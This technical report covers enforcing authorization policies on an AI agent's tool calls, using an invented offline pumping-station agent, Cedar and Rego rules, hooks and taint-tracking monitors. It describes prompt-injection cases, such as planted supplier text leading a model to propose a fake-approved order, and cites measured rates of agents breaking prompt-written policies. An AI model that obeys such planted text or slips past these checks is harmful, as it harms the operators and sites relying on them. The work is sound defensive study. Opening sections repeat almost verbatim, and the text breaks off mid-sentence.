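# Enforcing authorization policies inside AI agents, with and without a network connection

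## What it means to decide permissions inside an agent

An AI agent is a program built around a language model. The model reads a task and proposes actions, such as querying a database, writing a file or placing an order, and ordinary code carries them out. Each proposal is a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. An authorization policy is a set of rules, kept apart from the program's code, that lists which tool calls the agent may make and under what conditions. The software that applies these rules to every call can run on a server, in which case the agent sends a request over the network and waits for a decision. In embedded enforcement, the software runs in the agent's own process, or at least on the same machine, and needs no network connection.

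The rest of this report uses one invented example. A maintenance agent and its 3-billion-parameter language model run on a small computer at a remote pumping station. The agent's four tools are `read_sensor`, `write_report`, `adjust_valve` and `order_part`. It makes 2,000 tool calls a day, or about one every 43 seconds. The station's link to its operators can fail for 14 days, during which the agent would make 28,000 calls that nobody outside could see or stop. The station shares a parts budget of 3,000 euros with two other stations.

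Cheap hardware could plausibly handle this workload. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, ran a 3-billion-parameter model on a Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer, with no network access, and measured a median of 22 seconds per query. At that speed, 2,000 queries take about 12 hours. Their queries were short questions about retrieved text, though, and when they lengthened the prompt from three passages to five, the median rose to 36 seconds, at which 2,000 queries would take 20 hours. There is already security research on similar maintenance agents. *ConfGuard* (2026) is a monitor for predictive-maintenance agents that rejects calls whose values are physically inconsistent with a calibrated model of the machine.

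### The agent loop and where a check can stand

The model cannot operate a valve directly. *How tool use works*, by Claude developer Anthropic, explains that a model "never runs anything on its own"; it emits a request, and other code acts on it. The program first sends the model the task and a description of each tool. Suppose the model replies with a call to `adjust_valve`, naming valve 2 and an opening of 40 percent. This call is only text. The program parses it and runs the matching function, which drives the motor. The program then appends the result to the conversation and queries the model again, repeating this process until the model returns a message with no tool call.

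In that loop, an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it hands control back to the user, according to Bolin (2026) in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, an account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* that the same agent may take different steps on different runs of the same task. An operator therefore cannot approve the sequence beforehand, and each call has to be checked while the agent works.

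The permission check fits naturally between parsing the model's proposed call and running the function. Code that can refuse the call at that point is an enforcement hook. Anthropic documents that Claude Code, its coding agent, fires one event before every tool call and another after it. For the pumping station, only the event before the call is of much use as a control, because a check that runs afterwards can record what happened or keep the result from the model but can't stop the valve from moving.

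A permission check can also run at a lower level of the system. In Codex, according to Bolin, the sandbox covers only the built-in shell tool, and tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. *Kairos* (2026) goes further and puts the monitor at the host computer's input/output layer, on the grounds that a monitor at the point where the program dispatches tools can check only the actions an agent declares. If `write_report` opened an undeclared network connection, a monitor at the host's boundary would detect it, but a hook that had approved "write a report" would not. However, a monitor at that level often has to approximate where data came from and cannot determine in advance what the user intended, so it either refuses some legitimate work or lets some attacks through. The two work best together, with the hook as the main check and the host's own restrictions as a backup.

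Some tool calls cannot be checked locally. Anthropic runs certain tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and they have usually finished by the time the application sees that the model called them. The pumping-station agent has no such tools, which is one advantage of a local model.

### Why an instruction in the prompt is not enforcement

The simplest control is an instruction in the prompt, such as "never order parts beyond the budget." Models mostly comply with such instructions. But the model receives them as input text, alongside sensor readings, manuals and messages from strangers. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, says current models "do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt." A line planted in a supplier's data sheet can therefore compete with the operator's rule. Anthropic likewise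 tells Claude Code users that the model treats their instruction files as context, and that they should use a hook to block an action regardless of what the model decides.

*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) measured how often an agent violates a policy written in its prompt. The agent, Claude Sonnet 5, received requests designed to draw out a forbidden call. In every violating case the tool itself was permitted, and the violation came from the arguments, the data the call touched or the circumstances, as when a transfer exceeds a limit. Without the policy in its prompt, the agent carried out a violating call in more than 98 percent of these episodes. With the policy, even this capable model still did so in 13 to 15 percent, and it also refused about 9 percent of legitimate requests. Because the requests were adversarial, these violation rates don't measure how often the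 agent would fail in ordinary use.

*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports a weaker effect, with rules in the prompt cutting violations from 286 to 122 in 300 risky cases. I would not attribute all of the remaining 122 to disobedience, because the experiment withheld facts the agent needed to apply the rules. A decision engine without those facts would also have made mistakes.

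## What it means to decide permissions inside an agent

An AI agent is a program built around a language model. The model reads a task and proposes actions, such as querying a database, writing a file or placing an order, and ordinary code carries them out. Each proposal is a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. An authorization policy is a set of rules, kept separate from the program's code, that lists which tool calls the agent may make and under what conditions. Software must apply these rules to every call. If that software runs on a server, the agent sends a request over the network and waits for a decision. With embedded enforcement, the software runs in the agent's own process, or at least on the same machine, and decides without a network connection.

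The rest of this report uses one invented example. A maintenance agent and its 3-billion-parameter language model run on a small computer at a remote pumping station. The agent has four tools: `read_sensor`, `write_report`, `adjust_valve` and `order_part`. It makes 2,000 tool calls a day, or one every 43 seconds. The station's link to its operators can fail for 14 days, during which the agent would make 28,000 calls that nobody outside could see or stop. The station shares a parts budget of 3,000 euros with two other stations.

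Cheap hardware could plausibly handle this workload. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026), in *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, ran a 3-billion-parameter model on a Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer, with no network access, and measured a median of 22 seconds per query. At that speed, 2,000 queries take about 12 hours. However, their queries were short questions about retrieved text. When they lengthened the prompt from three passages to five, the median rose to 36 seconds, at which 2,000 queries would take 20 hours. Researchers have also already studied security for maintenance agents. *ConfGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that rejects calls whose values are physically inconsistent with a calibrated model of the machine.

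### The agent loop and where a check can stand

The model cannot move a valve itself. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, explains in *How tool use works* that a model "never runs anything on its own"; it emits a request, and other code acts on it. The program sends the model the task and a description of each tool. The model might reply with a call to `adjust_valve`, naming valve 2 and an opening of 40 percent. This call is only text. The program parses it and runs the matching function, which drives the motor. The program then appends the result to the conversation and queries the model again, repeating this cycle until the model returns a message with no tool call.

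An agent could make hundreds of tool calls in that loop before it hands control back to the user, according to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an account of OpenAI's coding agent Codex. An operator can't approve the sequence of calls beforehand, because the same agent may take different steps on different runs of the same task, as Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*. Each call therefore has to be checked as the agent makes it.

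The natural place for a permission check is after the agent parses the model's proposed tool call and before it runs the function. Code that can block the call at this point is an enforcement hook. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has built-in support for such hooks. Anthropic documents one event that fires before every tool call and another that fires after it. A check that runs afterwards can record what happened or keep the result from the model, but it can't prevent the action, such as moving a valve at the pumping station.

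Permissions can also be checked at a lower level of the system. In Codex, according to Bolin, the sandbox covers only the shell tool that ships with the program, and tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits. The design in *Kairos* (2026) puts the monitor at the host computer's input/output layer, on the grounds that a monitor at the point where the program dispatches tools can check only the actions an agent declares. If `write_report` quietly opened a network connection, a hook that had approved "write a report" would miss it, but a monitor at the host's boundary would detect it. But whether an effect is authorized often depends on where data came from, which such a monitor can only approximate, and on intentions that nobody can specify in advance. A monitor that can only allow or block will therefore either refuse some legitimate work or let some attacks through. An operator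 can use both, with the hook as the main check and the host's restrictions as a backup.

Calls to some tools cannot be checked locally. Anthropic runs certain tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and they have usually finished by the time the application receives a record of the call. The pumping-station agent, with its local model, has no such tools.

### Why an instruction in the prompt is not enforcement

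The easiest control to add is a sentence in the prompt, such as "never order parts beyond the budget." Models mostly comply with it, but they receive it as input text, along with sensor readings, manuals and messages from strangers. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that current models "do not enforce a security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt." A line planted in a supplier's data sheet can therefore compete with the operator's rule. Anthropic similarly warns Claude Code users that the model treats their instruction files as context, and tells them to use a hook to block an action whatever the model decides.

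In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) measured how often an agent violates a policy written in its prompt, using Claude Sonnet 5, a capable model. They generated requests designed to draw out a forbidden call. Every violation involved a permitted tool, but the arguments, data or circumstances broke the policy, as when a transfer exceeds a limit. Without the policy in its prompt, the agent carried out a violating call in more than 98 percent of these episodes. With the policy, it still did so in 13 to 15 percent, and it also refused about 9 percent of legitimate requests. Because the requests behind the violation rates were adversarial, those rates don't show how often violations would occur in ordinary use.

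*Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports that putting rules in the prompt cut violations from 286 to 122 in 300 risky cases. Some of the remaining 122 probably resulted from missing information rather than disobedience, because the experimenters withheld facts the agent needed to apply the rules. Software enforcing the rules outside the model would also have made mistakes without those facts.

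Correctly deleting one file can also make a small local model more likely to delete a later file that it should keep. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, tested 13 models, each small enough to run on one graphics processor, as the last check before an irreversible action such as deleting a file. Each model worked through ten items, one of which was under a restriction still in force, such as a legal hold. In one version of the queue, an earlier file had been under the same kind of hold, but the hold had been lifted, so deleting the file was correct. In the other version, that earlier file was an ordinary one. Qwen3.5-4B, which is close in size to the station's model, went from 2 violations in 192 runs with the ordinary file to 58 with the lifted hold, and the smaller MiniCPM5-2B went from 15 to 33. These figures are from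 the sampling settings where each model showed the largest effect.

These main tests did not include the rule in the prompt, so they measure a model's judgement more than its obedience. But Tian and colleagues also added a rule to a telecom customer-service benchmark, and all four models tested there broke it more often right after a correct look-alike case. They also calculate that if each request has a 5 percent chance of a violation, at least one violation is more likely than not by the fourteenth request. At the station's call volume, an error in one call per thousand would mean 28 errors in a 14-day outage.

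The sentence in the prompt is still worth writing because a fall from 98 percent to 15 percent is large, and an agent with the rules in its prompt should waste fewer calls on proposals the hook will refuse.

### One request, from hook to engine and back

Enforcement outside the model takes two components. The decision engine evaluates a request against the policy and returns allow or deny. The enforcement hook holds the tool call until the engine returns a decision, then lets the call proceed or blocks it. NIST, the US standards institute, calls the engine the policy decision point (PDP) and the hook the policy enforcement point (PEP). *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) defines a common format for the messages between them. A request names a subject (who would perform the action), an action, a resource and, optionally, a context such as the time of day.

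Say the model proposes to order a pump seal for 180 euros. The hook holds the call and builds this request:

```json
{
  "subject":  { "type": "agent", "id": "station-1-maintenance" },
  "action":   { "name": "order_part", "properties": { "price_eur": 180 } },
  "resource": { "type": "part", "id": "pump-seal" },
  "context":  { "budget_left_eur": 3000 }
}
```

One rule in the policy allows `order_part` when the price is no higher than the money left in the budget. The engine compares the price of 180 euros with the remaining budget of 3,000 and returns `true`, so the hook runs the function and the order goes out. If the price were 3,200 euros, the engine would return `false`, and the standard would require the hook to block the call.

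An agent can keep working after a denial. *A Policy-Aware Agent Loop with Cedar and OpenClaw* demonstrates a hook placed immediately before tool execution in OpenClaw, an agent framework. The model receives each denial as a structured result that includes the reason, so it can look for a cheaper seal or ask a person for approval. Repeating the request doesn't help, because a deterministic engine returns the same answer as long as the policy and the inputs stay the same. A language model in the engine's place can change its answer. When Tian and colleagues sent a refused request ten times, each time in a fresh session with the correct precedent in its history, the most affected model allowed the request at least once in about three-quarters of cases.

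The engine does not operate the valve itself, and the hook contains no rules, so operators can change the policy without rewriting the agent. Gazitt and colleagues also define the messages independently of how they are sent, so the engine can run across a network or within the same process. Deciding permissions "inside an agent" means deciding them inside the agent's program but outside its model.

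The engine's decision depends heavily on what the hook puts into the request, because the engine cannot tell whether a price is wrong or a budget figure is old. It also evaluates one call at a time unless the hook includes earlier calls in the context. Kaptein and colleagues argue that the violations organisations care about often arise only from a sequence of calls. For example, an agent may be allowed to read a database and to send an email, but doing one after the other can amount to a leak.

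### What the check must satisfy

The standard for judging such a mechanism is much older than language models. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, reported to the US Air Force on how people with different security clearances could share one computer. His panel had to assume a malicious user with legitimate access, which is close to the position of an agent that holds real permissions and reads text from strangers. The panel's answer was the reference monitor, a mechanism that validates every reference by a program to data, devices or other programs against a list of authorized ones. It has to meet three requirements:

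- It must be tamper-proof.
- It must always be invoked.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests "the completeness of which can be assured".

Anderson's example of failure was a commercial system of the day, the HIS 635 computer under the GCOS III operating system. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own memory, but most of the operating system ran in a state that suspended this check, so it did not always apply. If the whole operating system is treated as the monitor instead, the monitor had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse completely, and successful break-ins had already shown that it could not protect itself.

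At the pumping station, "always invoked" means that every route to the valve motor passes through the hook. A single forgotten retry routine that calls the motor function directly would break this requirement. Anderson's corollary is that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism and must meet the other two requirements.

A check is harder to protect from tampering when it runs close to the agent it restrains. If `write_report` can write to any path on the disk, the agent can overwrite its own policy. *Agenra* (2026), a design for authorizing agents' tool calls, lets the agent request calls but never change the policy or issue approvals, and it requires protection for both the monitor and the code that dispatches calls. Its implementation keeps this boundary within a single Python process, so the boundary does not hold against arbitrary Python code. Kaptein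 and colleagues object more generally to checks inside the agent's process, because an agent that can write and run code could, in principle, write code that bypasses them. This objection is sound for a coding agent but weaker for an agent with four fixed tools, provided that none of them executes code. It is one reason to discuss separately where the engine should run.

The size requirement rules out a second language model as the engine, because nobody can test billions of parameters as exhaustively as a few dozen rules and a small evaluator. Shang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model to judge tool calls against written policies, and it still let a violating call through in about 8 percent of hostile episodes. They intend it for policies that exist only as prose, and accept that where someone has written complete executable checks, those can judge the calls directly.

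Even a perfect reference monitor rests on assumptions. Anderson left out proof of identity, physical protection of the machine and faulty hardware, and an unattended pumping station has weak physical protection. A monitor also can't enforce a rule that nobody wrote.

### When the decision has to be local

Whether the engine must run alongside the agent depends on the network connection. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis propose five connectivity regimes for deployments, C0 to C4. Their scheme is not an established standard, and it concerns offline AI in general. The last column below applies it to authorization.

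| Regime | Connection | Where the model runs | How updates arrive | A local decision is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C0, cloud-connected | Persistent broadband | Cloud, or cloud and device | Continuously | Faster |
| C1, edge-assisted | Cloud reachable, but delay or privacy favours local computing | Device, with the cloud as fallback | Frequent synchronization | Faster |
| C2, offline-capable | Works offline, synchronizes periodically | Device | In scheduled windows | Necessary while offline |
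| C3, disconnected with controlled updates | No routine two-way link | Device | Signed files over approved channels or media | Necessary |
| C4, air-gapped | No physical link to outside networks | Device, with everything installed beforehand | By hand, with verification before use | Necessary |

At C0 and C1 a remote engine can answer every call, and a local one only saves the network round trip. But even good links sometimes fail, and an agent that depends on a remote engine must then either stop (fail closed) or act unchecked (fail open). An operator who can accept neither is in effect planning for C2. At C3 and C4 a "local" engine can run on a different machine from the agent, as long as both are at the isolated site.

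Disconnection also changes the main threat. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis consider it to be data leaving over the network at C0 and C1, while at C3 and C4 it comes from removable media, insiders, covert channels and the supply chain for updates. In the same comparison, they describe a bundle of prompts or policies as a few kilobytes in size, readable by a human auditor and deliverable over any kind of connection.

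The pumping station belongs in C2. For that regime, the two authors stress the integrity of updates and limits on how stale the device's information may become. The parts budget shows why staleness matters. If the links fail before anyone has ordered anything, each of the three stations still records 3,000 euros as available. Their engines can then approve 9,000 euros of orders in total, even though each one applies the budget rule correctly.

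## Writing rules the device can apply alone

The three stations can overspend because the budget rule on each one reads a figure that the other two can change. A rule works through an outage only if the engine can evaluate it without the network and the device holds every fact it reads. The policy language largely determines whether evaluation can ever need the network. No language can supply a missing fact, so whoever writes a rule has to check which facts it depends on.

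### A Cedar policy for the pumping station

Cedar is an open-source language that AWS, Amazon's cloud division, developed specifically for authorization. A Cedar request has the same four parts as the earlier JSON request, except that the subject is called the principal. Each rule begins with `permit` or `forbid` and a scope, which limits the rule to certain principals, actions and resources. Conditions may follow, introduced by `when` or `unless`. Four rules would cover the station:

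```
// R1: reading sensors and writing reports
permit (
  principal == Agent::"station-1-maintenance",
  action in [Action::"read_sensor", Action::"write_report"],
  resource
);

// R2: opening valves, up to 60 percent
permit (
  principal == Agent::"station-1-maintenance",
  action == Action::"adjust_valve",
  resource
) when { context.opening_pct <= 60 };

// R3: ordering parts within the budget
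permit (
  principal == Agent::"station-1-maintenance",
  action == Action::"order_part",
  resource
) when { context.price_eur <= context.budget_left_eur };

// R4: never moving a valve that a technician has locked out
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"adjust_valve",
  resource
) when { resource.locked_out };
```

The earlier order for a 180-euro pump seal, with 3,000 euros left, satisfies R3 because the principal line matches the agent, the action line matches `order_part`, the resource line accepts anything and the price condition is true. The agent's second request is to open valve 2 to 40 percent while a technician is repairing it.

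| Rule | Order a seal for 180 euros | Open valve 2 to 40 percent |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Action does not match | Action does not match |
| R2 | Action does not match | Scope matches, 40 ≤ 60: satisfied |
| R3 | Scope matches, 180 ≤ 3,000: satisfied | Action does not match |
| R4 | Action does not match | Scope matches, valve locked out: satisfied |
| Decision | Allow | Deny |

Cedar denies any request that satisfies a `forbid` rule. It allows other requests only if they satisfy at least one `permit` rule. The order of the rules makes no difference. If someone adds a fifth tool to the agent and forgets to write a rule for it, Cedar denies every call to that tool. R4 also continues to apply whatever `permit` rules the operators add later.

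### When a fact is missing

Cedar skips any rule that produces an error. If the record for valve 2 has no `locked_out` field, Cedar skips R4, so R2 still permits the call and the valve moves while the technician is working on it. Cedar's designers considered denying every request that triggers an error, but then one faulty rule added to a hundred good ones could stop an application completely. Instead, Cedar returns the errors with its decision, so the hook can deny the call if it finds any.

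Cedar also has a validator, which compares rules with a schema, a description of the expected data. According to Cedar's security guide, it can detect a rule that reads an optional field without first checking that the field exists. The obvious repair is to write `resource has locked_out && resource.locked_out` in R4. That removes the error but leaves the danger, because the condition is simply false when the field is missing, and R4 still doesn't apply. A safer R4 forbids the movement unless the device knows that the valve is free:

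```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"adjust_valve",
  resource
) unless { resource has locked_out && !resource.locked_out };
```

### What Cedar guarantees and what it leaves out

Cedar rules cannot read files or contact the network, and evaluating one rule cannot affect another. The language has no loops, so evaluation always ends. Its developers wrote a formal model in Lean, a programming language whose compiler checks mathematical proofs, and they use automated tests to check that the production engine behaves like the formal model. Cedar does not limit the size of a request, so the hook should, because the AI model writes the arguments and a very long one could exhaust the memory of a small computer.

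The same restrictions let software analyse a policy for all possible requests at once, by turning the rules into formulas. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a rule that can never allow anything, because it requires a customer to be in the gold and platinum tiers at the same time. Another rule allows every order, because it accepts quantities of at least 100 or below 100. The analysis can also compare two versions of a policy. In one update, a condition added to an `unless` clause looked stricter but narrowed the exception, so an order for 73 limited-edition items went from blocked to allowed. Such an error matters more at the pumping station than in a data centre, because the operators may have to wait 14 days to correct it.

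Cedar has no floating-point numbers or regular expressions, according to AWS's *Limitations*. Its decimal type holds up to four decimal places, and its text matching offers only a `*` wildcard. The station can avoid the first limit by giving prices in cents and pressures in whole millibars. The second is more awkward because `PS-*` accepts any text after the hyphen. A rule that should accept only real part numbers therefore needs a list of them.

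### Rego and the calls that fail offline

Rego is the language of Open Policy Agent (OPA), a widely used general-purpose decision engine. It extends Datalog, a database query language, to nested documents such as JSON, according to OPA's *Policy Language*. Rego can search and transform these documents and has a large library of built-in functions, including ones for regular expressions. An operator with complicated input data may well prefer it to Cedar.

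One of those functions, `http.send`, queries a server during a decision. Open Policy Agent's *HTTP* lists a default timeout of five seconds. If every one of the station's 2,000 daily calls waited that long, the agent would spend 2.8 hours a day waiting. The larger problem is that a failed query normally produces an undefined result and evaluation continues. For example, a rule might deny an order if the manufacturer's server lists the part as recalled. When the link is down, that rule has no effect, and an order for a recalled part can go through. An `allow` rule that needs the server's reply also becomes undefined, and the hook then has to treat the undefined result as a denial.

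Operators can find rules that need a network connection before they ship them. Open Policy Agent's *Operations* describes how OPA's build command accepts a list of permitted functions and rejects any policy that uses others. For an offline device, the list should leave out `http.send` and `net.lookup_ip_addr`, which looks up internet addresses. Relying on the device's engine to disable them is riskier. In the source code of docs.rs' *newton-regorus 0.2.0*, a lightweight Rego interpreter, `http.send` always returns undefined, so a rule that depends on it would load normally but never take effect.

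### Rules that follow information

The four station rules use only the details of the call being checked. But whether the agent should open a valve can depend on what led it to try. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a monitor that records every message, tool call and tool result as an event. It links two events whenever the earlier one may have influenced the later one. Its policies are written in Datalog, where `:-` means "holds if."

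Suppose that `order_part` returns a reply written by the supplier, which could contain planted instructions. Three rules in FORGE's style would keep that text from influencing the valves:

```
Tainted(e) :- SupplierText(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f).
Deny(a)    :- ToolCall(a, "adjust_valve"), Tainted(a).
```

The first rule marks the supplier's reply as tainted. The second marks any event that depends on a tainted one, and because the rule refers to itself, the mark spreads along a chain of any length. The third blocks a valve call at the end of such a chain. The chain can pass through several agents, so if one agent summarises the supplier's reply and a second makes a valve call based on the summary, FORGE still blocks the call.

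Before each call, the monitor waits until its graph contains everything that led up to the call. It then collects facts about the call, its history and the caller's authenticated identity, and applies the rules to derive everything that follows from them. `Deny` overrides `Allow`, and if the rules derive neither, a default chosen by the operator applies. Evaluation always ends with a single answer, even for rules containing "not," as long as no rule depends on its own negation. FORGE lets rules call outside functions to reach other data sources, so an offline policy has to exclude functions that use the network.

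Following information this way can block a lot of legitimate work. FORGE assumes that each message from the model depends on every earlier message in the conversation. After one supplier reply, the station's agent could not move a valve until the program started a new conversation without that reply. Palumbo and colleagues also tested a finer policy that examines individual arguments, but it still lowered completion of ordinary tasks on one benchmark from 84 to 63 percent. For the pumping station, it may be simpler to discard the supplier's free text and return only an order number to the model.

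### Rules with memory

A limit on the number of calls needs only one number from the past, but some component has to store it. Cedar keeps nothing between requests, so the hook has to put the current count into the context. A fifth rule could then limit the agent to three orders a day:

```
// R5: at most three orders a day
forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"order_part",
  resource
) unless { context has orders_today && context.orders_today < 3 };
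```

Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization* documents a ready-made hook that supplies such a count. The hook uses the tool's name as the Cedar action, copies the arguments into the context, and adds `call_count`, the number of successful calls to that tool in the session. The count is part of the agent's saved state, so it survives a reload. A daily limit needs a separate counter, which the developer can add through a function that extends the context. The documentation says the condition `call_count < 5` allows four calls and denies the fifth, but a counter that starts at zero and increases after each success would allow five, so the exact limit is worth testing.

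Counting only successes is risky for purchases. If the link fails just after an order reaches the supplier, the tool might report an error, leaving the count unchanged, and the agent might order the part again. *Agenra* avoids this by counting each attempt against the quota before the tool runs and never reversing the count. But three failed attempts would then use up the day's orders. That is probably the right choice for `order_part`, since a duplicate order costs money and a late one usually causes only a delay.

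Agenra keeps its counters in an enforcement core written in Lean, as part of the current task's record. It checks each call against two lists of permissions, one from the user and one from the application, and keeps separate counters for each list. The counters, like the policy, must be stored where the agent can't change them, because an agent that can write to the file holding its count can reset the count.

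Limits also make policies harder to revise. Suppose one permission allows a single adjustment of valve 2, and the next allows a single adjustment of valve 1. An operator then widens the first to cover either valve. If the agent adjusts valve 1, Agenra counts this against the first permission that fits, which is now the widened one. The agent can then adjust valve 1 again but not valve 2. Widening the permission has therefore blocked a legitimate job that adjusts valve 1 and then valve 2.

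A better way of choosing which permission to count a call against would not always help. If one permission covers valves 1 and 2 and another covers valves 1 and 3, the engine has to count a call to valve 1 against one of them before it knows which valve comes next. Agenra instead checks a revision before the operator installs it, looking for a proof that every sequence of calls possible under the old permissions remains possible under the new ones. In a set of 51 revisions written for the test, it certified all 21 that preserved the old sequences and none of the 30 that broke one. The check does not assess safety, so it would pass a revision that raised the limit on orders from three to thirty.

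### Listing the facts a rule reads

To find out whether a policy can work offline, its author can list every fact the rules read and ask whether the device holds it. For the station, the list is short:

| Fact | Rule | Source | Available during an outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's identity | R1–R3 | Configuration of the hook | Yes |
| Tool and valve opening | R1–R5 | The proposed call | Yes |
| Price of the part | R3 | The proposed call or a parts catalogue | Yes, if the device stores the catalogue |
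| Whether a valve is locked out | R4 | Technicians' work orders | Only if technicians can record it on site |
| Orders today | R5 | Counter and clock on the device | Yes |
| Money left in the budget | R3 | Ledger shared by three stations | Only as a copy |

Although the proposed call already includes a price, the hook should look the price up in a stored catalogue, because a misled model can enter 18 euros for a part that costs 1,800. The lockout rule needs a change at the station, such as a computer-readable switch beside each valve. No local change would let the device enforce the shared budget alone.

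Open Policy Agent's *External Data* describes five ways to give an engine its facts. They can arrive in a signed login token, in the request, in a bundle with the policy, or in separate updates sent to the engine. The engine can also fetch them during evaluation, which is the only method that always needs the data source to be reachable when the engine decides. For the pumping station, the request suits facts that originate on site, such as the order count and the valve switches. The catalogue changes slowly, so it suits a bundle, which also guarantees that the rules and their data arrive together.

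### The objection from relationships

Some permissions depend on facts that would make a very long list. A person may be allowed to open a drawing because she belongs to a team, the team owns a folder, and the folder contains the drawing. Relationship-based access control stores each link as a record and derives permissions by following the links. AuthZed's *Policy Engines Don't Work for AI Authorization. Here's Why* (2026) argues that agents need this model. AuthZed sells hosting for SpiceDB, a database for such relationships, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

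AuthZed argues that the microsecond decision times policy engines advertise don't include the time spent collecting the data and delivering it to the engine. It also expects people to treat agents increasingly like colleagues, sharing documents with them and adding them to teams, so that an agent's permissions change during a task. Any list prepared in advance would miss those changes. AuthZed concludes that the engine should consult a current graph of all the relationships, which in practice means a large central database. It accepts that policy engines work well when the request contains all the data needed for the decision.

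Cedar's guide includes a rule that lets every member of a group see all of one person's photos with a certain tag. AuthZed therefore overstates its case against Cedar when it says that a developer following Cedar's photo-sharing example would have to write a new rule each time a user needs another photo. The point about collecting data is stronger, since someone still has to supply the engine with the group's membership list.

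A device needs only part of the graph for that. Open Policy Agent's documentation points out that the server preparing the device's bundles can remove everything the policy doesn't use. The station needs only the links among one agent, its valves, the parts it may order and the technicians who may lock out a valve. This works because the operators know in advance which resources the agent can use. For an office assistant that might open any of a million documents, no small subset would be enough, and AuthZed's objection holds. The subset also misses changes made during an outage, but a disconnected station could not query a central graph.

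### Compiling a written policy

Most organisations already have rules in ordinary prose, and translating them by hand is slow. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, describe a compiler that turns a written policy into a gate, a program that checks each tool call without using a language model. It works in four passes:

1. Ordinary code splits the document into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause, choosing their conditions from a fixed vocabulary that a person has prepared. It does this five times, and the compiler keeps only proposals that a majority of the runs agree on.
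3. Ordinary code compares each proposed rule with the definitions of the tools, and repairs or rejects rules that cannot work.
4. The compiler writes out the surviving rules, each with the sentence it came from, and a report of every repair and rejection.

While the agent runs, the gate takes facts only from tool results and the user's own messages. If the model writes that the user has approved a payment, the gate ignores that claim. An approval from the user covers one attempt, so a retry needs a new approval. On an airline customer-service benchmark, the gate reduced the share of state-changing calls that broke the rules from 66 percent to under 3 percent.

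Without the third pass, many of the rules would have been useless or harmful. One retail policy required the agent to authenticate the user at the beginning of the conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that authenticate users, so no conversation could proceed. At the pumping station, "check the pressure before doing anything" could become a rule that blocks `read_sensor` until the agent has read a sensor. Other rules required the user's confirmation for simple lookups, or relied on an argument the tool did not have. Yu and colleagues found structural defects of this kind in 37 percent of the proposed airline rules and 13 percent of the retail ones. A much larger model made some of the same mistakes.

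If an argument is missing, a rule that requires something before a call will block the call permanently, while a rule that prohibits something will never apply. NOMOS therefore prefers requirements to prohibitions for approvals, for the same reason that the safer version of R4 requires proof that the valve is free.

Structural checks don't show whether a rule does what its author intended. A telecom policy instructed the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request, but the compiler produced a rule that prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue. The rule used real tools and real conditions, so it passed every structural check. Yu and colleagues found the error by replaying recorded conversations in which the unrestricted agent had completed its task. The rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests. AWS also uses a language model to draft Cedar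 rules, then checks them for conditions that are impossible or always true. Those two checks would probably miss this error, because the reversed rule blocks some requests and allows others.

Palumbo and colleagues don't guarantee that FORGE translates prose into rules correctly either. They check that every written requirement has a rule and that every rule comes from a written requirement. NOMOS can also miss a deadlock in which two rules that look sound individually each block the tool needed to satisfy the other. A new station has no recorded conversations to replay, so its operators would first have to produce some, for example by running the agent against simulated pumps. They should also compare each compiled rule with the sentence that produced it, which would take perhaps an hour for a policy covering four tools.

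## Intercepting every tool call and describing it correctly

A correct rule still gives the wrong answer if the hook misdescribes the call. R4 protects a technician only if the request names the right valve and the lockout status is still true when the motor starts. For each call, the hook works through six steps:

1. **Intercept.** It stops the call before the function runs.
2. **Normalize.** Code known as an adapter converts the call from the format of the runtime, the program that runs the agent loop, into a standard request.
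3. **Add facts.** It fills in whatever the rules need and the model can't vouch for, such as the lockout status.
4. **Ask.** It sends the request to the decision engine.
5. **Obey.** If the answer is "allow", it runs exactly the call that the engine judged. After any other answer, or an error, it runs nothing.
6. **Report.** It returns the tool's result or the denial to the model.

Most agent programs already offer a place to intercept tool calls. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) lists hook points in OpenClaw, Cursor, Claude Code, LangChain and CrewAI, and at each one no tool runs until the policy decision is made. The pumping station's program is small, so its developers can send calls to all four tools through a single function and put the hook there.

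### Where the facts come from

Suppose a planted line in a data sheet has misled the model, and it proposes this order:

```json
{
  "tool": "order_part",
  "arguments": {
    "part": "pump-seal",
    "price_eur": 18,
    "approved_by": "operator",
    "purpose": "emergency repair"
  }
}
```

If a rule waived the budget for approved emergency repairs, and the hook copied these arguments into the request as facts, the model could obtain the waiver just by writing that it had one. So could anyone whose text the model reads. The NOMOS gate ignores such claims for this reason. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows*, go through the request field by field and fix which source their monitor, RAC, accepts for each. RAC keeps the model's own labels and explanations only for diagnosis, and it blocks the call if a required field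 has no accepted source. Applied to the order, the same discipline looks like this:

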